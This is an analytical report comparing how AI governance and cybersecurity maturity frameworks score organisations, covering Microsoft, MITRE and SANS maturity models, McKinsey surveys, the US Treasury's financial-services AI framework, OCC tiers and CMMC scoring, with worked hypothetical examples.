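Dotan and colleagues expect their guidelines to produce "vast variations" between assessors, who may disagree about what counts as evidence or how highly to rate the same evidence. They call the subjectivity "a feature, not a bug" because the aim is to communicate reasoned judgements. In a comparison of frameworks, GSMA seems to dismiss the model as a "subjective assessment without actionable tools".

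The 2024 trial was the obvious place to measure the variation between assessors. It was a hackathon in which 180 active participants submitted 54 evaluations, and the organisers used the results to improve the model. All Tech Is Human's account does not report how far the assessors agreed, and the design would have made agreement hard to measure, because participants could assess their own employer from inside knowledge or any other company from public information. Unless two assessors score the same company from the same evidence, no one can tell whether a difference in their scores comes from the assessors or from the companies.

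Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, ran this kind of test on a related task. Two assessors rated 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects on a scale from 0 to 3. Both used the same frozen copy of each project and a list of the files that counted as evidence. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29.

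Given how often each assessor used each rating, they would have agreed about 32% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. Here it is (60 − 32) ÷ (100 − 32), or 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A version that treats near misses leniently gives 0.73, but near misses do change a score under the rules of Dotan and colleagues.

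The two assessors mostly disagreed when a project's documentation described a practice but no separate file proved it. In the largest disagreement, one assessor gave a project 0 for scanning its code for vulnerabilities and the other gave it 2. Company assessments rely heavily on such descriptions, and Dotan and colleagues have no fixed list of evidence, so their assessors might well agree less often than these two did.

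Naik and colleagues found a similar dependence on evidence when they used language models as judges. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. The agreement on unchanged evidence is less impressive than it looks, because the ratings varied little to begin with. Of the 30 agents, 17 were at one stripe, one was at another level, and 12 were undetermined.

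More detailed guidelines would not remove every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated AI answers to people seeking help, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and did so consistently, because they held different views of what an AI system should do for a person in distress. Rating companies is a different task, but input diversity raises a similar question of principle. An assessor who believes that the people affected by a system should help shape it will expect far more consultation than one who thinks a customer survey is enough, and an average of their ratings would represent neither view.

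Anyone who uses a panel of assessors could easily check for such problems by keeping each person's scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) used a mixed panel to score software vendors from 1 to 10 but did not keep the individual scores, so agreement could not be calculated. The paper lists fixing this as a required improvement. It also warns of the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. An assessor impressed by a long, well-written policy might rate coverage, robustness and input diversity all high, and the company would get a 5 because of one document.

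## Five-level maturity models from Microsoft, MITRE and SANS

Microsoft, MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government) and the SANS Institute (a cybersecurity training company) each describe what an organisation looks like at five levels of maturity, so an assessor can pick the closest description. Dotan and colleagues instead let assessors decide what counts as low, medium or high. The five-level descriptions are useful for deciding what to improve next, but nobody appears to have tested whether organisations at the higher levels cause less harm or suffer fewer attacks.

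### How the three organisations built their models

Microsoft's model covers responsible AI, an industry term for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and similar concerns. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023, *Responsible AI Maturity Model*) consulted about 90 people to build it. In 47 interviews, they asked specialists and product staff to describe practices they had seen and say which seemed more or less mature. They then worked with 56 experts inside Microsoft, in 23 focus groups and 17 more interviews, to fill gaps and write the levels. The model has 24 dimensions: five about the organisation as a whole, ten about how teams work together, and nine about specific tasks such as measuring risks.

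The levels therefore reflect what practitioners regard as mature, and they depend on which practitioners took part. The maturity model came from a user-experience (UX) research group, and UX researchers and designers were among the participants. Two of the 24 dimensions are about UX staff, and to reach level 4 for the timing of its work, a team must start UX work before it develops the AI model. A group of lawyers or security engineers would probably have defined rather different levels.

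*The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) sets out six pillars with 20 dimensions, based mostly on a review of commercial maturity models, CMMI's appraisal process and NIST's AI standards. Some dimensions overlap. The level descriptions for "Governance" and "AI Data Governance" are identical, so one new oversight committee could move an organisation up on both. The descriptions of the top two levels of "Solution Monitoring" also match those of "Robust and Reliable".

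The SANS model is narrower because it covers only security. In *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook*, Cochran (2026) built it on existing guidance, including the AI RMF, and divided it into three pillars. Protect covers defending AI systems against attack, Utilize covers using AI to detect and respond to threats, and Govern covers policy and oversight. A panel that included contributors from Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance reviewed the model, and practitioners tried it in field assessments.

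| | Microsoft | MITRE | SANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 5 | Latent, Emerging, Developing, Realizing, Leading | Initial, Engaged, Defined, Managed, Optimized | Unaware, Reactive, Defined, Managed, Optimizing (each has a second name, such as Ad Hoc) |
| What moves an organisation up | Meeting every desirable criterion of one level before the next | Reaching the benchmarks of one level before the next | Higher scores, with documents to support them |
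| Overall score | Advised against | Calculated by an assessment tool | Weighted average with two caps |

### One dimension through all five levels

Microsoft's dimension for identifying risks shows what separates one level from the next. The last column applies it to the hypothetical lender's loan-screening model.

| Level | Microsoft's description | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams do not know what counts as a risk; only auditors, journalists, new employees or other outsiders raise one | A newspaper reports that the model rejects creditworthy applicants from one district |
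| 2 | Teams come across risks by accident | An analyst notices the pattern while preparing an unrelated report |
| 3 | Teams investigate occasionally, without involving the people affected, and may be unable to set priorities | After a complaint, staff look through some rejections and argue about what to fix |
| 4 | Teams investigate systematically, with input from the people affected, but still struggle to set priorities | Staff complete a standard impact assessment and consult applicants, then cannot agree which of nine problems comes first |
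| 5 | Teams follow a documented plan, engage deeply with the people affected, weigh costs and benefits using data, and review the assessment at least once a year | Staff repeat the assessment every January and before any new use, and rank problems by the number of applicants harmed |

At level 2 the lender's own staff find the problem, and at level 3 they look for problems on purpose. Level 4 adds a method and the views of applicants, and level 5 adds a schedule and a way to set priorities. An assessor could check the lower steps by asking who found the last few problems and how. The step from 4 to 5 is harder to judge because the assessor has to decide when "stakeholder input" becomes "deep engagement".

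A team must meet every criterion, so a lender that reviews its model every January but never talks to applicants stays at level 3. By contrast, under Dotan and colleagues' scoring rules, strong coverage can partly make up for weak consultation.

A team at a higher level on this dimension does not necessarily protect its customers better. Vorvoreanu and colleagues describe some level 3 teams that cannot decide which risks to tackle and give up on responsible AI altogether because a perfect system is out of reach. A level 2 team that finds one serious fault by chance and fixes it has done more for its customers than those teams have. Microsoft has a separate dimension for mitigating risks, so it makes sense to read the two together.

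MITRE's descriptions are more uniform. On most dimensions, an organisation has nothing in place at level 1, is working on something at level 2, has approved it at level 3, monitors it at level 4 and uses the data to improve it at level 5. This pattern is easy to apply but is a poor measure of quality. The lender would reach level 3 for transparency once it had approved a way of explaining its decisions and begun using it, even if rejected applicants couldn't understand the explanations.

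Some levels also take more work to leave than others. Vorvoreanu and colleagues say that leaving levels 1 and 2 often takes the most work, because the organisation has to create processes from scratch. Bloedorn and colleagues give a similar warning about moving from level 1 to level 2.

### Evidence and caps in the SANS model

SANS tries hardest to stop organisations from overrating themselves. *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), SANS Institute's ten-minute online version of the assessment, has 15 questions, five for each pillar, each scored from 0 to 5. An organisation that can describe a practice but cannot point to a document, policy or metric should give itself at most 2. By default, Protect and Govern each count for 35% of the total and Utilize for 30%, but the weights vary by industry.

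Two rules then limit the result. The overall stage cannot be more than one above the Govern pillar, or more than one above the lowest pillar. Suppose the lender scores 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 1 for Govern. Its weighted average is 0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 = 3.6, but the rules hold it at Stage 2. (The rule about Govern seems to be redundant. Govern is one of the three pillars, so the lowest pillar can never be above it, and the other rule is always at least as strict.)

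Asking for evidence improves on a bare self-rating, though in the online version nobody checks that the documents exist. Having the right documents also doesn't mean an organisation gets good results. To score 4 on incident response, it must, among other things, track how long it takes to detect and respond to AI incidents. A lender that takes 40 days to notice a fault and records this accurately meets that condition, while one that notices within two hours but keeps no records does not. Still, once a lender tracks its detection time, its board can ask whether that time is falling, which is more useful to know than the stage.

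SANS also overstates what documents prove. In its launch announcement, SANS Institute (2026) says that a 30-person company with evidence for Stage 2 is more secure than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documentation. The enterprise might have good defences it hasn't documented. Even on SANS's own scale, the missing documents would only lower it to Stage 2, the same as the small company.

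### Adopting AI and managing its risks

An organisation can become better at using AI without becoming better at controlling it. MITRE's model, subtitled "A Path to Successful AI Adoption", measures both. One of its pillars covers ethical and responsible use, and it has dimensions for monitoring and security. It also has a dimension for usage and adoption, and its top level for culture describes an organisation that "accepts and embraces AI on an enterprise-wide basis".

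MITRE's assessment tool turns the answers to 20 multiple-choice questions, one per dimension, into a score. If that score were a simple average, a lender that rose from level 2 to level 5 on culture, innovation, platforms and usage would gain 0.6 of a level (12 points over 20 dimensions) without changing how it tests for bias. It would probably also have more AI systems that could go wrong.

The two kinds of maturity can conflict. If the lender withdraws its chatbot for repeatedly misleading customers, it reduces its risk but also its use of AI. Vorvoreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the most mature action is sometimes "to not build the system".

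The SANS model has a similar problem in its Utilize pillar, where a security team that uses no AI to detect threats scores 0 or 1 on the question about threat detection. Suppose a company scores 5 for Protect, 5 for Govern and 1 for Utilize because its security team prefers conventional tools. Its weighted average is 3.8, but the cap again limits it to Stage 2. A customer who saw only the stage could not tell this company from the lender with almost no governance.

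It would be better to report adoption separately and use it to decide how much risk management an organisation needs. SANS partly does this. Cochran advises organisations that use AI heavily but whose staff know little about it to bring Govern up to Stage 3 immediately.

### Choosing a target level

Microsoft, MITRE and SANS all say that not every organisation should aim for the highest level. Vorvoreanu and colleagues write that level 5 may be neither applicable nor desirable for some. MITRE says the target depends on each organisation's mission, resources and business practices. Cochran recommends Stage 2 for organisations that barely use AI, Stage 3 or above for most that process regulated data or offer AI to customers, and Stage 5 for those that want AI security to set them apart from competitors.

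This advice is sensible, partly because the top levels often describe leading an industry rather than reducing risk. At Microsoft's level 5 for policy, a company's internal rules are advanced enough to inform outside standards or laws. SANS gives its highest score for governance structure to organisations that influence industry standards. The RAI Institute, a membership body that sells assessments, has a similar five-stage model. In its *Our Responsible AI Maturity Model*, organisations at the final stage "lead the industry". Not every organisation can do that, and a regional lender can treat its applicants well without meeting any of these criteria.

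But if the right level varies, a level alone does not show whether an organisation is doing well. Suppose two lenders with identical systems are both at level 2 for monitoring. One sets a target of 2 and reports that it has met its goal. The other sets a target of 4, reaches level 3 a year later and still reports a gap. Anyone who compared only the gaps would rank the first lender higher, although the second now has better monitoring.

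Progress is easier to judge if the organisation sets its target before the assessment, publishes it alongside the level, and ties it to facts that outsiders can check. SANS's recommendations help with this because the lender, which handles regulated data and runs a customer chatbot, would have to explain a target below Stage 3. However, SANS has not published evidence that Stage 3 is enough for such a company. As with NIST's tiers, the target also depends on the organisation's own risk tolerance, which its customers may not share.

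Bloedorn and colleagues suggest reassessing every six to 12 months to track progress, and warn that reaching a target can take years. They tell a large organisation to use the lowest level among its relevant business units. This prevents an excellent team's score from obscuring a weak one's, but it also means that nine units out of ten could improve without changing the organisation's overall level.

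### What self-rating surveys found

The best current figures come from McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which reports a survey of about 500 organisations run in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. The organisations' average maturity in responsible AI was 2.3 on a scale that runs up to 4. At level 2, an organisation is still integrating its practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. Only about a third reached level 3 or higher in strategy, in governance, or in controls on AI agents.

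The average in the previous round was 2.0. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes that round, which covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and placed about 36% of them at level 2. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, compares the two rounds by region:

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
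| Asia-Pacific (without China) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Europe | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Latin America | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| North America | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Practices may well have improved. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% over the same period, and a company is unlikely to be wrong about whether it has a policy. But a rise of 0.3 is small given how much the survey changed. The second sample was about a third smaller, and McKinsey added a dimension for AI agents, which probably held the average down because organisations scored poorly on it. The published figures for the earlier round are also hard to reconcile, since McKinsey gave the United States 2.4 while Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1.

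Many respondents were also rating work they were responsible for. McKinsey reports that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated governance team, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. This comparison is partly circular because the score includes governance. Organisations that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI also scored higher and reported larger profits from AI, but companies able to spend that much are mostly very large and differ from the rest in many other ways.

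*Responsible AI in the Global Context*, an older and larger survey, shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. Senior executives at 1,000 organisations answered up to 39 questions in February and March 2024. The researchers excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million and focused on those that had identified AI risks or expected regulation, so the sample was probably more mature than businesses in general.

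They scored policies and processes separately from safeguards on AI systems. A safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully operational and 0 otherwise, and the average determined the level. A company with ten half-implemented safeguards would score 0 and be placed at level 1, which describes an organisation that does not mitigate its risks. A company that had finished two and not started the other eight would score 20, which is level 2.

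### Maturity scores and incidents

No published study has tested whether higher levels in any of the three maturity models lead to better results. Vorvoreanu and colleagues planned a pilot with teams inside Microsoft, which could show whether staff understood the levels but not whether higher levels prevented harm. Bloedorn and colleagues cite research on the financial benefits of AI, not on the effects of reaching a higher level. SANS's field assessments come closest to such a test, but SANS has not released data from them on breaches or losses.

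McKinsey's survey covered both maturity and incidents. Average maturity rose between the two rounds, while the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8%. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that called their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. These changes are based on very few organisations. Eight per cent of each sample is roughly 60 organisations in the first round and 40 in the second, so the number with three to five incidents went from about 18 to about 20.

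Maturity may still help despite these figures, since companies were also using more AI and may have become better at noticing incidents. But the figures cast doubt on what respondents said about their own policies. A quarter credited responsible AI policies with reducing the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Only 8% reported any incidents in either round, so it is hard to see how so many could have had fewer.

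McKinsey could run a better test by publishing incident rates for organisations at each maturity level, adjusted for exposure and detection. It would also need a much larger sample, because only about 40 organisations reported incidents.

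## Adoption stages in the US financial sector's AI framework

In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary version of the AI RMF for banks, credit unions, insurers and investment firms. A firm first identifies which of four stages describes how much AI it uses, and the stage determines how many controls it should have. A firm that hardly uses AI has little to control, so a low stage is not a poor rating, unlike level 1 on Microsoft's or MITRE's scale. US bank regulators had taken a similar approach to cybersecurity in a tool they withdrew in 2025.

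### The Cybersecurity Assessment Tool

Federal and state regulators coordinate their supervision of banks and credit unions through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). In June 2015, the FFIEC released the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT), a voluntary self-assessment in two parts.

A bank first rated its inherent risk, the risk it faced before counting its defences. Staff looked at factors such as its internet connections, online services and record of attacks, and chose one of five levels from Least to Most. They then rated the bank's maturity in five areas, including security controls and incident response, as Baseline, Evolving, Intermediate, Advanced or Innovative. To claim a level in one area, the bank had to meet every statement for that level and all lower levels. Managers then compared the risk and maturity ratings. Regulators expected maturity to rise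 with risk but set no single required level.

Two banks at Baseline in every area would rank as equals on maturity alone, even if their risk ratings differed. Suppose one has a single branch and no online payments. Its risk is Least, so Baseline could well be enough. If the other sends thousands of wire transfers a day and runs a mobile app through several vendors, its risk is Significant and Baseline is a serious shortfall.

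The regulators announced on August 29, 2024, that they would withdraw the CAT a year later, according to *Cybersecurity* (2024) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* gives the date as August 31, 2025, and describes the tool's basic security controls as sound. The regulators were withdrawing the CAT because newer resources had become available, and they had decided not to update it to reflect version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and CISA's performance goals. The Federal Reserve's letter to supervisors, *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool Sunset Statement* (2024), gives the same reason.

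No single tool replaced the CAT. FFIEC referred banks to the NIST and CISA documents. It also referred them to two industry tools, without endorsing either: the Center for Internet Security's controls and a cybersecurity profile from the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations. Credit unions could keep using a separate toolbox that their own regulator supports. The regulators expected CISA to publish goals for the financial sector in 2024, but these were not ready when the CAT ended.

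The tool was in use for ten years, but the regulators did not report whether banks whose maturity matched their risk had suffered fewer attacks, which would have been the most useful thing to learn from it.

### 230 control objectives in four stages

CRI also publishes the AI framework. More than 100 financial firms and other bodies contributed to it, working with regulators in a group that the Treasury helped run. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes the framework as "scalable and flexible" enough for institutions of different sizes.

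KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes the framework's four parts. (KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped write the framework and sells help with applying it.) A questionnaire determines a firm's adoption stage. A matrix lists 230 control objectives, which are specific things a firm should do, and shows the stages at which each applies. A guidebook explains how to use both. A reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of "effective evidence" for every objective. This guide is more than 400 pages long, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

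The matrix keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds the objectives under the subcategories. For example, NIST's Govern 1.1 covers understanding, managing and documenting the legal requirements for AI. The first objective under it, GV-1.1.1, is for the firm to identify the laws, regulations and contracts that apply to its AI, build them into its policies and operations, and verify that it still complies when they change. Govern, which covers policy, roles and oversight, has 81 of the objectives, more than a third of the total. Measure has 59, Map 47 and Manage 43.

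The descriptions of AI use in this table follow KPMG, and the numbers come from FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Stage | How the firm uses AI | Control objectives | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | None in critical functions; older systems and no modern AI | 21 | 21 |
| 2, Minimal | Isolated tools for non-critical tasks | 126 | 105 |
| 3, Evolving | AI drives some outcomes but not critical business decisions | 193 | 67 |
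| 4, Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions in critical functions, using sensitive data or the firm's own models | 230 | 37 |

The number of objectives increases most between the two lowest stages, Initial and Minimal. A firm that moves from one to the other, perhaps by giving its staff one approved writing assistant, has six times as many objectives to meet.

### A credit union and a large bank

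The questionnaire covers six dimensions: business impact, governance, deployment model, third-party AI, organisational goals, and data sensitivity. FTI Consulting explains that a firm starts with the Stage 4 statements and works down, stopping at the first stage where a statement for any of the six dimensions applies. Lower-stage answers on other dimensions therefore cannot offset a firm's riskiest use of AI.

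A hypothetical credit union with 40 employees uses AI to summarise internal meetings and search its own policy manual. It is at the Minimal stage, which has 126 objectives. The Evolving statements do not fit because AI does not affect what happens to members or process their data, and the Embedded statements do not fit because AI makes none of the credit union's decisions.

A large bank has built its own models to block suspicious payments and approve credit cards within seconds. The bank matches a statement at Stage 4, so it can stop there, and all 230 objectives apply to it.

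The credit union then buys a tool that approves car loans of up to $10,000 without human review. Because the tool makes its own decisions using members' financial data, a Stage 4 statement would probably apply, and the credit union would go straight from 126 objectives to 230. This is defensible, since being refused a loan by a faulty model harms an applicant as much at a small lender as at a large one. But the work could overwhelm a small staff. If each objective took five hours to carry out and document, 230 would take 1,150 hours, or about seven months of one employee's time.

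Firm size is not one of the six dimensions. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) praised the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, for letting expectations scale with firm size as well as with the importance of each use. CRI wrote that small institutions could otherwise be "crushed by compliance costs". Its own questionnaire protects small firms from those costs only while they use AI for minor tasks.

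Some firms are harder to assign to a stage. FTI Consulting describes a mid-sized bank that uses a chatbot to direct customers to the help desk and gives all employees ChatGPT. FTI thinks the bank could call itself Minimal but recommends Evolving, which has 67 more objectives, because a single employee who enters customer data into ChatGPT may expose the bank to more risk than managers realise. According to KPMG's summary, Minimal use is not external-facing, so the chatbot alone might rule that stage out.

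A firm also needs a list of its AI systems before it can answer the questionnaire, yet building that list is one of the tasks in the matrix. FTI points out that a bank may know all about its chatbot but very little about how its employees use ChatGPT. A firm with an incomplete list may choose too low a stage and leave out controls it needs, so the firms that know least about their own AI could end up with the fewest controls. FTI advises making a rough inventory first and choosing the higher stage when in doubt. This is sensible, although FTI is a consulting firm and has an interest in longer lists of controls.

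### Comparing firms and tracking progress

The stages make comparisons fairer because all firms at the same stage have the same list of objectives. If the credit union meets 113 of its 126 objectives before it buys the loan tool, it can reasonably compare its 90% with the figures for other firms at the Minimal stage. A firm can drop an objective from its own Target Profile, but to drop one here it would have to depart openly from CRI's list.

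The stages can also show when a firm's use of AI has outgrown its controls. Once the credit union buys the loan tool, 230 objectives apply, and the 113 it meets are 49% of them, down from 90% before. The percentage falls because its members face a new risk, not because its controls have become worse. A ladder that rated only its practices would give it the same score as before. Anyone tracking its progress therefore needs both the stage and the number of objectives it meets, since the fall in the percentage alone would look like neglect.

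But firms choose their own stage. A bank that has met 120 objectives, all on the Minimal list, can report 95% if it calls itself Minimal but only 62% if it calls itself Evolving. A manager who wants a high figure has a reason to choose Minimal, especially when an honest assessor could choose either stage, as in FTI's example. A percentage also gives every objective the same weight, so writing an acceptable-use policy adds as much to the total as checking the accuracy of the loan tool.

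Some advisers make the stages harder to interpret by treating them as maturity levels. FTI uses that term, and Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute’s Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* says that institutions can use the framework to "assess their current maturity". They can do that with the matrix, but not with the stage alone. A bank that lets AI decide who gets a credit card is at Embedded even if it has none of the 230 controls in place, and its board might mistake "Stage 4" for a sign of good risk management. The stage names add to the confusion, because Evolving was a level of better security in the CAT but is a level of greater AI use in the AI framework. CRI further blurred the distinction between AI use and maturity by making governance one of the six dimensions that determine the stage.

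### Whether the controls work

Objective GV-1.2.3 calls for an acceptable-use policy for AI. A bank could show an assessor the policy and every employee's signature even if some employees still paste customers' details into a public chatbot. The Cyber Risk Institute itself warns that employees may get around controls on unapproved tools, a practice known as shadow AI. Records of how often staff try to send customer data to such tools would be better evidence than signatures, but they would miss anyone using a personal phone.

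Other objectives are easier to test. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the framework includes mechanisms for quickly shutting down a system that performs inconsistently. The large bank could time a drill in which staff switch off its payment-blocking model. If they needed nine hours, the bank would have a shutdown procedure but a weak control. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, had called for automated circuit breakers that disconnect AI agents when their outputs go outside set limits. The shutdown objective meets that request only partly, because a person may have to notice the problem first, although American Banker treats it as meeting the request.

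The reference guide leaves a lot to each firm's judgement. KPMG stresses that its examples of evidence are illustrative and do not guarantee that a firm will satisfy a regulator or an auditor. Firms should also weigh the value of any evidence against the cost of producing it. This spares small firms some unnecessary paperwork, but it could also let one bank support an objective with test results and another with a memo, and both count it as met.

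Evidence can also go out of date. CRI notes that generative AI can give different outputs under identical conditions, and recommends continuous monitoring over the traditional testing used for fixed software. A chatbot that quoted every fee correctly in January might misquote some in June, particularly if the vendor has changed the underlying model.

The firm answers the questionnaire and compares its practices with the matrix, or pays a consultant to do so. Unlike most of the maturity models, the framework gives examples of specific evidence that an internal auditor or outside reviewer can request, but it doesn't require anyone to request it. Companies that want an outside assessment need a separate certification scheme.

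CRI told the Financial Stability Board that many institutions could depend on a few similar models, so that one failure would spread quickly through the financial system. No single firm's assessment shows this risk. If 300 credit unions used the same vendor's loan tool, each could meet 90% of its objectives and a single fault in the tool could still affect the members of all 300.

### Use of the framework in 2026

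Neither the Treasury nor CRI appears to have published figures on how many firms use the framework. Trade groups have publicised it, including the community bankers' association ICBA in *Treasury releases two AI resources*, but that does not show that any of their members completed the questionnaire. MeriTalk reported that a Treasury official, Cory Wilson, told the press the department's AI resources were meant particularly for small and mid-sized institutions. The most useful figure to collect would therefore be how many of those firms use the framework. The Treasury may struggle to collect it, as it has with the same figure for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

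Companion guidance came out later than planned. The Treasury had intended to release six AI resources in February, but ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) did not report the release of the last four until March 26.

Lowenstein Sandler expected state regulators to consult the framework as a guide to good practice and advised auditors to study the evidence examples. CRI asked the Financial Stability Board to cite the framework in its final report on AI adoption. These statements are evidence of ambitions for the framework more than of its use.

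In April the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced SR 11-7, their long-standing guidance on the risks of financial models, which CRI had used as one of its references. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized this for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

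The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title is the new federal name for AI. The OCC classifies each use of AI separately, by its possible consequences and how far the system acts without human control. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

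The OCC's framework has four illustrative tiers. Tier 4 is for tools under full human control with no exposure of sensitive data (Jones Day, *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*, 2026), and Tier 1 is for the most critical uses. Real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting is in Tier 2 (Legal 500, *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*, 2026). The large bank's credit-card model would therefore be in Tier 1, while a tool for summarising routine meetings might be in Tier 4. The bank as a whole is at Stage 4 on CRI's scale. The two scales run in opposite directions, which is likely to confuse people who use both.

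A bank can still use the stage to decide what the whole company needs and the tiers to decide which systems to test most. Examiners should also consider a community bank's size and complexity, according to Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks' Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar argument about overseeing cyber risk (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026).

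The OCC did not intend its tiers as a measure of progress. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC set no mandatory scoring formula and does not expect banks to assess themselves with the framework. But OCC examiners can inspect a bank's records and question its staff, so they are better placed than a consultant with a checklist to find out whether a control works. Their findings on individual banks are normally confidential, so customers and researchers cannot use them to compare banks. OCC examiners would not visit the credit union with the new loan tool, because the OCC does not supervise credit unions.

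## Outside certification under CMMC and ISO/IEC 42001

A certificate is meant to be shown to outsiders, who can rely on it without repeating the assessor's work, whereas a bank's customers cannot see what its examiners found. The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers how contractors protect sensitive information, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how organisations manage AI. Outside checks under either scheme make it harder for organisations to claim practices they do not follow. It is still unknown whether certified organisations suffer or cause fewer incidents.

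### From contractors' own statements to CMMC

Since 2016 the Defense Department has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive government information that is not secret, such as some engineering drawings of weapon parts, to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. For years the department mostly took bidders' word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not implement the requirements consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department announced CMMC the same year. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the current version, describes the aim as moving away from "self-attestation".

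The first version of CMMC, published in 2020, was a true maturity model. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which developed the original Capability Maturity Model, helped write it. It had five levels, each with a list of security practices and, above level 1, a separate test of how firmly the company had established them. At level 2 a company needed written policies, and at level 3 it needed a plan with staff and funding. A company with every practice for level 3 but no such plan would have received a lower level. At level 4 a company had to measure whether its practices worked, and at level 5 it had to standardise and improve them across the organisation.

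The department received about 750 public comments on the rule that introduced this design, and many companies objected to its complexity and cost. In November 2021 the department cut the five levels to three and dropped the separate maturity processes.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, which is less sensitive than CUI | 15 | The company, every year |
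| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At levels 2 and 3, a company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

CMMC kept "maturity model" in its name, but its levels now depend mainly on the information a contract involves, so a machine shop at Level 1 may be better run than a missile maker at Level 3. The levels are therefore more like the adoption stages in the financial sector's AI framework than Microsoft's or MITRE's maturity levels. The change made assessments simpler, because an assessor can check whether a company scans its network more easily than whether its scanning is "optimized". But it also removed the level 4 test, which had required companies to check whether their practices worked.

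The new rule took effect in December 2024. A second rule, which put CMMC into contracts, took effect on November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and began a four-phase rollout. Phase 1 required self-assessments. Phase 2, due a year later, would have required outside certification for many Level 2 contracts. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and ordered a 60-day review, as MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reported. A September 3 memo then told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements, and the pause was still in force when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on November 18, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The 110 requirements still apply. The DoD CIO, the office that runs the programme, says it is enforcing them through self-assessments and selected government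 assessments.

### How a CMMC score is calculated

A Level 2 assessor starts from 110 points and subtracts points for each unmet requirement, according to eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*. The deduction is five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, three if its effect is specific and confined, and one if it is limited or indirect. Only two requirements, on encryption and on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), can earn partial credit.

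Suppose a hypothetical parts maker machines brackets for military aircraft and has these gaps:

| Gap | Points subtracted |
|---|---|
| Nobody scans the network for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Only administrators and remote users have multi-factor authentication | 3 |
| Files are encrypted, but with software that lacks federal validation | 3 |
| Four requirements with a limited or indirect effect | 4 |

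Its score is 110 − 15 = 95. A company that meets every requirement gets final status. One that scores at least 88, or 80% of the maximum, can get conditional status and has 180 days to close the remaining gaps. However, conditional status allows only certain gaps, mostly those worth one point, plus encryption that lacks validation. The parts maker therefore fails with 95, while a rival with 22 permitted one-point gaps gets conditional status with 88. If the parts maker starts scanning and gives all its staff multi-factor authentication, its score rises to 103 and it can get conditional status. A second assessment must confirm within the 180 days that it has closed the other gaps, or the status expires.

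These weights improve on a plain count of the requirements a company meets. They also allow negative scores. A company that had the mandatory security plan but met none of the other 109 requirements would score −203.

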